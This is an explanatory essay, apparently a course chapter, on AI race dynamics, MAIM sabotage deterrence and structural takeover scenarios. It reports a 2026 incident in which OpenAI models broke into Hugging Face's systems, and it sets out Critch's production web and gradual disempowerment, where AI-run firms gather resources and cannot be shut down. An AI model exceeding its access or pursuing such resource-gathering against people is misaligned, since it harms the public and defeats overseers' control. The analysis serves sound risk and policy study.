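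When everyone's capability is known, the leader lowers its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worth matching. That level equals the size of the lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.2 takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. A team with a lead of 1 or more takes all of them, but safety can go no higher, so races with larger leads cannot make up for the low safety in close ones.

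When μ and *e* are both low, a race can be more dangerous if each team knows only its own capability than if it knows every team's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that friendly teams in such a race share more and that hostile teams keep more to themselves. But they point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

All of this concerns information about capability, but reliable information about precautions could help, because teams that can check each other's safety work can agree to do more of it. It may be hard to share this without also revealing capability, since an inspector who sees how a company tests its next model also learns how capable the model is.

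### The unilateralist's curse

Armstrong's teams want to win, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group can act too rashly even if every member cares only about the common good. One example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

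Suppose an action, such as releasing a dangerous model, has a true value of −1, so it should not happen. Each actor estimates the value with a normally distributed random error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. That requires an error of more than 1, which has a probability of 16%. With five independent actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. With ten actors, it is 82%. No actor in this example is biased or selfish, but the one with the most optimistic error determines whether the action happens.

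Real developers read the same research and hire from each other, so their errors are not independent. The true figure for five would therefore lie between 16% and 58%. The model also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, which a founder who believes the "better us than them" argument would deny.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's case shows how the two ideas can combine. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., he thereby started the British project by himself. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

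An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without talking to anyone, by demanding better evidence when more people could act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, each of four actors should go ahead only if the estimated value is above 1. In their example, this rule cuts the chance of the harmful action from about 50% to 9%, while an action with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues against treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents, however rational. But a company would have to treat its own confidence as a warning sign, and its investors would probably object.

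Another objection is that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall in the past, perhaps because societies were too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues accept this possibility. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, and most others with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak.

When everyone has to agree, the curse can instead block a good action. If a joint slowdown has a true value of +1 and any of five developers can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly judges it harmful is again 58%.

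### Whether a careful leader pulls the others up

A good reply to all this is that some developer has to lead, and a careful leader is safer than a careless one. The Armstrong model partly supports this, because in it a team with a long enough lead takes full precautions. But long leads become rarer as more teams join. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which in the example above is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

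Amodei relies on a different mechanism, the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far too low and that a company in second place could also get the others to improve.

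The record of published safety policies gives some support to both. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to pause training if its models outran its safety controls. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* reports that Anthropic replaced it with a nonbinding framework. Anthropic's chief scientist,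 Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Kaplan's reasoning is hard to fault from inside one company, and it is what we would expect from the Armstrong model. Competition has not removed all restraint, though. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the threshold was crossed. A company that decides for itself whether it has reached its own threshold will be tempted to raise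 that threshold slightly.

### The call to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that incident, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety. Its signatories warned that companies may soon automate AI research, so that AI systems design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. This process is known as recursive self-improvement.

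The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their central point is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma described at the start of this subject, and the signatories are in it themselves.

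Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help.
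- Those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call.

On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for American law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and the government could block risky training. He still opposes a general pause. Anthropic has also acted by itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

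The gap between a wait of 14 days and one of 60 to 90 days is a rough measure of how much competition reduces caution. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the shorter wait wholly inadequate and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half, about the delay of "an extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow.

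### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked the proposals twice. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). In response to the November plan, he spoke of "regulatory capture", where rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

A reasonable answer to Sacks's September question is that a company that stops alone loses its place while the others carry on. A joint stop is legally risky, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look much like a cartel. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is clear. The competition law that protects renters from RealPage's clients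 may therefore make a safety agreement harder. Sacks has a point about smaller steps, since Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its 14 days.

The concern about regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Rules that keep developers in their current positions benefit the leader, and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. Investors did not seem worried by the November plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the plan, according to Parekh, although investors may only have thought that a two-week wait would cost the company little.

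On the other side, a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly burden the companies at the frontier. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm interested only in protecting itself would ask for the opposite. Motives may also matter less here than they seem to, because a rule that makes the race safer does so whether its author wanted safety, market share or both. Congress can judge the rule without knowing which. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be trusted to set its own pace, and a law written by somebody other than Amodei would meet that objection.

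VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. The US government has also shown it can slow developers down. In the summer of 2026, it forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, according to Nolan. Premise 1, that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone does, looks weaker within the United States than it did in 2015.

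### The same argument between countries

The argument for racing looks stronger when the rival is China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This argument has the same four premises as before, except that "we" now means the democracies. A Chinese official who distrusts Washington could just as easily make the same argument.

Whether the case for racing is sound depends a good deal on what China is doing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see three dangers in an American attempt to get there first: the United States might lose the race, the race might lead to war, and the winner might lose control of the superintelligence it built.

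People who take the danger seriously disagree about how far America can slow down alone. Amodei would use export controls on chips to protect the American lead while developers take more care. In the Armstrong model, this would reduce the risk by widening the gap between the top two teams, but it would probably also add to the risk by raising the enmity between them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would have America pause research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious about a joint slowdown, then negotiate one, and resume research only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

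The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in September 2026 to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

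An incident channel helps with the problem described earlier, in which one government mistakes an accident or a stray operation for an attack, but it does not slow either side's AI development. Neither government has announced a limit on that development or a way to verify one, and apart from threatening to sabotage the other's project, each still has to rely on the other's restraint.

### Whether talk of a race helps to start one

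Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has argued for years that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave distinguished three possible sources of harm: talk of a race, even if nobody is seriously racing; an actual race; and somebody winning it.

The earlier Stag Hunt example shows how this could work. In it, even a peaceable government should automate its defences once it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its rival will do so. If speeches about an AI race raise its estimate from 20% to 30%, it has a reason to start, and its decision then confirms that there is a race. American officials have used this language openly. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!".

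Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see a self-fulfilling prophecy in safety standards too. They argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards for military AI, and that the resulting unreliable systems would weaken the country they were meant to protect. As a counterexample, they cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found modern risk analysis. During a real arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. An AI project with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone would expose each person to 100 times Starr's upper limit.

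The argument that calling AI development a race fuels competition is more convincing for governments than for companies. A government can wait to see what its rival does, though it gives up some security by waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, investors and engineers, and would still do so if everyone stopped calling it a race.

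## Sabotage as deterrence: a proposal for preventing a rival's superintelligence

A government that fears losing the race to superintelligence could try to stop its rival from finishing. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a theory of deterrence based on this possibility in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, every great power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that comes close to giving it dominance, so none of them tries.

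### Why a rival's lead looks like a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the danger that motivates the theory to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement in which AI does all the work. A lead of a few months could then become enormous. Whoever held it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could build defences, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Russia could not rely on an American promise to use such power peacefully. If the United States lost control of the system, everyone else would suffer too, so even its allies would have reason to object.

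MAIM is therefore meant to prevent both domination by one country and loss of control over AI. The conflict it addresses can arise even if both countries mean well. The leading country may want superintelligence to cure diseases and protect itself, and the country that sabotages the project may only want to keep its own citizens safe. AI that worked perfectly would remove the fear of losing control, but it would make domination easier, and a war over data centres would still kill people.

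A binding promise about how a state will use its AI would help to reassure rivals, but it may be hard to make. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether the United States could write a rule into its AI that forbids helping to overthrow foreign governments. The AI would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to bind itself in this way. The forum post *AI Neorealism* also suggests that AI systems may be unable to make credible commitments to each other if they are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their owners. A corrigible AI would let its owner delete Delaney's rule, so corrigibility makes it harder to reassure a rival even though it helps to prevent loss of control.

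### From spying to missiles

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder that starts with espionage, which governments already practise on each other's AI developers. Covert sabotage comes next, such as spoiling a training run without leaving obvious traces. The ladder then continues through cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Delaney's list goes further and includes hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out electronics across much of the country.

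*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They show that states will sabotage a rival's nuclear programme, though North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. They are poor evidence that sabotage would be safe between the United States and China, because none of the three targets could have retaliated with anything like a superpower's arsenal.

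Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that sabotage is stable by itself. They expect states to be tempted into it whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and they propose conditions that would make it less dangerous:

- Governments make clear which AI activities would provoke them, and keep talking as the technology changes.
- They respond in steps, so that a rival can back down after a cyberattack and before a missile strike.
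- They avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.
- They gradually replace spying with verification, such as checks on where chips are and inspections of data centres.

Delaney draws two further measures from the original strategy. States could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and have milder options than missiles.

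Under this proposal, each country would leave its most valuable project open to attack by its main rival. The United States and the Soviet Union set a partial precedent in 1972, when they agreed by treaty to limit their missile defences. But a model that Chinese intelligence can reach is probably easier for criminals to steal too, which conflicts with the strategy's other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

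### When a frightened government strikes

Suppose government A believes that rival B's success would do 100 units of harm to A's citizens. A strike would certainly stop B's project but would do 20 units of harm through lost trade, retaliation and risk of war. If *p* is the chance that B succeeds without a strike, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*. A therefore does better to strike once *p* is above 20%.

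A cannot observe *p*, so it has to estimate it from what it can see. Suppose B's project is either ordinary, with a 5% chance of success, or a crash programme, with a 50% chance. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a crash programme, A's overall estimate of B's chance of success is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, which is low enough that A waits.

Then B stops publishing research and closes its laboratories to foreigners. B would always do this if it were running a crash programme, and might do it one time in five with an ordinary programme, to prevent theft. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is facing a crash programme rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%. This raises A's estimate of *p* to 21%, which is above the threshold, even though B may only have improved its security.

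A short deadline makes this worse. If A's spies could find out within a month whether B is running a crash programme, and B could not finish before then, A should wait for their report. It would then strike only if they found such a programme, so its expected loss would be about 10, half the loss from striking at once. But if B is about to move its computers underground, where A cannot reach them, A has to choose now between striking, with a certain loss of 20, and waiting, with an expected loss of 21. It strikes, even though it still thinks B's project is probably harmless.

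B may be making the same calculation. If A responded to B's silence by closing its own laboratories, B would also arrive at 21%. Each government would then have a reason to attack, even if both were peaceful and both projects were ordinary.

A strike that stops the project with probability *q* and causes losses of *C* is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C* / (100 × *q*), so the threshold rises with the losses and falls as the strike becomes more likely to work.

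| Type of attack | Cost to the attacker | Chance of stopping the project | Attack if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles against exposed data centres | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Missiles against protected data centres | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| The same, with a stronger threat of retaliation | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| A cyberattack that will probably fail | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The last row illustrates Karl Mueller's point that poor odds of success do little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing (in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). Under MAIM we should therefore expect a lot of minor sabotage, and each incident would give the victim a reason to become more secretive.

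Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to reach a similarly gloomy result. His simplest model puts the United States and China in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Games in which people play the part of governments provide some weak evidence too. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams who think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

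Real governments are usually more cautious than these models suggest. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, although they took the threat seriously. Leaders also know that their estimates are poor, so they may want a large margin for error before starting a war based on one.

Experts also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one, so a faster and more open race might be safer. In the example, most of the added safety would come from openness, because a fast race in secret would leave A with a high estimate and no time to check it.

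### Submarines, launchers and the fear of a first strike

The figure of 100 in the example depends heavily on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that a rival could undermine a country's "secure second strike", its ability to retaliate, by destroying the whole arsenal at once, cutting the communications that carry a launch order, or building much better missile defences.

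AI might help with the first of these by combining data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, a danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised in 2019. If the leaders of a purely defensive state believed war was coming anyway, destroying the other side's missiles on the ground would save millions of their own citizens. The other side would know this and might launch before it lost its weapons.

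James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 only 33% of the time (0.99¹¹⁰). Even at 99.9%, the chance that at least one survives to retaliate is about one in ten. The chances may well not be independent, since one breakthrough in tracking could expose every submarine at once. But as Fearon also argues, nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker would still not know whether its true figure was 99% or 80%.

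The defender also has many ways to respond, most of which do not require advanced AI. It can build decoys, choose routes at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. A state facing a perfect missile shield could take the frightening step of smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities to preserve stability.

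*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the opposite view, that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that states have preserved their deterrents so far because military technology advanced slowly enough for them to adapt, but that automated weapons research could outpace their countermeasures. The post compares this to the United States acquiring finished intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers.

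Fearon's case seems stronger for countries with large and varied forces, because the defender needs only a few surviving weapons, so the attacker has to succeed everywhere. It is weaker for a small arsenal or a very sudden advance. He accepts that AI could somewhat improve a first strike's odds of success, but thinks the main danger is mutual fear in an intense crisis and that a planned attack out of the blue is much less likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly expects people to keep the launch decision, but warns that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines could make them more likely to choose war.

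If Fearon is right, the argument for MAIM is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and China's arsenal would give China much more protection against an America with superintelligence. If that protection lowered China's expected loss from 100 to 40, its threshold for a strike that brought a loss of 20 would rise from 20% to 50%. But nuclear weapons offer no such protection against an AI that nobody controls, so the half of the argument about loss of control would remain.

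### Red lines and what spies can see

AI progress has no red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, where any country would know if a nuclear weapon exploded on its territory. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some abilities arriving long before others. Delaney adds that a country could exploit this by expanding its computing power slightly each month, so that no single month's expansion would justify an attack.

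The same difficulty applies to a proposal that predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this kind of enforcement assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

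Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, but nobody has taken down the US power grid.

The comparison is limited because everyone can see a blackout, while a recursion would happen inside a company's computers. AI already helps to build its successors, so a foreign intelligence service would have to tell whether people still did 10% of the work, 1% or none, which even the developer might not know for sure.

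Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. The supporters answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a declared policy of sabotage makes each mistaken estimate more dangerous because states may act on it. David Abecassis of MIRI also objected that recursive AI self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections it would take months to years.

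### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

AI's physical infrastructure is currently easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also cite lax security at most developers and fragile chip supply chains. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues replied that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread training across many sites.

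*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone. China might find even a conventional missile attack hard to use. According to Delaney, it does not seem to have long-range missiles that Washington could recognise as non-nuclear in flight, so American officers might have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the attack was nuclear.

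The RAND critics raised a more basic problem. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the rival down, make it spend money on protection, and reveal how determined the rival was. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but deterrence is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. They also doubt that any state would press on at all costs in the face of such sabotage.

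### Retaliation and different views of the stakes

MAIM also depends on both governments seeing roughly the same danger. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Beijing might plan to copy American advances quickly, in which case spying would serve it better than sabotage. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government expects a sudden, decisive defeat. China has no reason to attack if it isn't frightened, but America could fail to notice when that changes.

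Hendrycks and Khoja think security officials on both sides already understand the stakes. They also argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Mueller distinguishes pre-emptive attacks, which come just before the enemy's own and may be legal, from preventive attacks, which stop a threat that is still developing and are usually illegal. Most attacks under MAIM would be preventive. The target might also be a private company that saw itself as the careful one in a commercial race.

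In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds, partly because a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, so it does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. This answers the objection to the analogy but does not address how the victim might respond. An American president who suspected China of destroying a data centre would face pressure to retaliate, and might be wrong about which country was responsible.

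Delaney puts rough probabilities on the whole sequence, taking China as the likely saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the whole sequence occurs. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that someone can find the logic of MAIM persuasive and still think it will probably fail.

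### Making a strike less tempting

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that reverse MAIM's advice on protection. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own, watches the other closely, and avoids falling far behind. He argues that this is closer to what prevented war between the superpowers during the Cold War, since neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, including ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

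Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic. The earlier example shows how both sides could be right. Protecting B's data centres raises A's threshold from 20% to 40%. If A's estimate stays at 21%, protection prevents the strike. But if A takes the protection as proof of a crash programme, its estimate jumps to 50% and it attacks anyway. Protection is therefore safer when B can show what the protected computers are doing, which is why both supporters and critics of MAIM want better verification.

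## An economy of loyal AI systems that stops serving people

The last of the six cases is the most speculative. In it, nobody sabotages a rival or attacks a neighbour, and most people get richer for a long time. Grace (2020) gives a short version in *Misalignment and misuse*. Bob can buy an AI that plans business strategy, which will determine whether his firm struggles or thrives. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. Grace expects him to buy it anyway, much as companies run petrol vehicles even when their leaders believe climate change will eventually be catastrophic.

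The systems in Grace's example slowly gather resources and influence. Their only real aim is for certain businesses to succeed on paper, and they eventually put all the resources in the universe into thriving 21st-century firms. Bob got what he paid for, but the people harmed had no part in the purchase, and most of them are not yet born.

Bob could hardly have prevented this by himself. If a million owners face the same choice and each purchase adds equally to the danger, he would give up his livelihood by not buying and reduce the danger by only a millionth. That makes the risk structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. But the example only partly meets the condition that the AI does roughly what its owner intends, because Bob never wanted a universe full of small businesses. Grace says the outcome needed both Bob's choice and an AI with the wrong aims. It is much harder to say whether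 AI systems with the *right* aims could lead to a similar loss, and most of the debate since then has been about that.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how a whole economy might go the way of Bob's firm:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them, and can even settle quarrels.
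2. Firms that automate their management act faster and negotiate better. The others fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it.
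4. One of the companies develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. The companies sell people a wealth of goods very cheaply. Banks with human managers are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even the companies' own directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
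6. People finally agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy what people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Competition law gives little protection here. American antitrust cases rest largely on harm to consumers, such as the overcharging in the pricing experiments described earlier, but customers of the production web get good deals until almost the end of the scenario.

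In one of Critch's variants, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports on how each company's spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This variant fits well-meaning actors best, since a minister who relaxes the rules gives voters a growing economy with more goods and services.

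All the variants end the same way, and Critch calls what they share a "robust agent-agnostic process". A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. In these variants, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Fixing or closing one company would leave that pressure in place, so Critch wants people to reduce it as well as build AI that cares about human survival.

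The first two steps are easy to believe. The sixth is much harder, because the people who own these companies and sit on their boards breathe the same air as everyone else. Critch's explanation is that the companies only loosely aim at production, and their true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from the early days of the software boom. This sounds like ordinary misalignment, as critics pointed out.

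### Why states and firms have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in many small steps, even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI plots to take power.

They start from the claim that these systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that the systems have always needed human work and thought to run. A government that starved its population would soon have no soldiers or taxpayers, and a company needs workers and customers.

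Much of the economy depends on the second reason. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers. They then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

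Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment can make it hard to see absolute disempowerment coming. In the paper's simplified model of automation, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so a decade of rising wages would not disprove the theory.

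States have depended on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and willingly obey the law. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper treats this dependence as a main reason why governments became more responsive. It compares these states with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their people. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* makes the same point about tax officials, noting that AI systems in their place would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents.

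A made-up example shows how citizens can lose leverage over their government while everyone gains money. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 80 comes from people's work. A national strike that halves the revenue from work costs the government 40% of its total. After automation, it collects 300, of which only 30 comes from people's work, so the same strike costs it 5%. The government could use the extra 200 to pay every household a generous income, but citizens would have much less power to make it keep paying.

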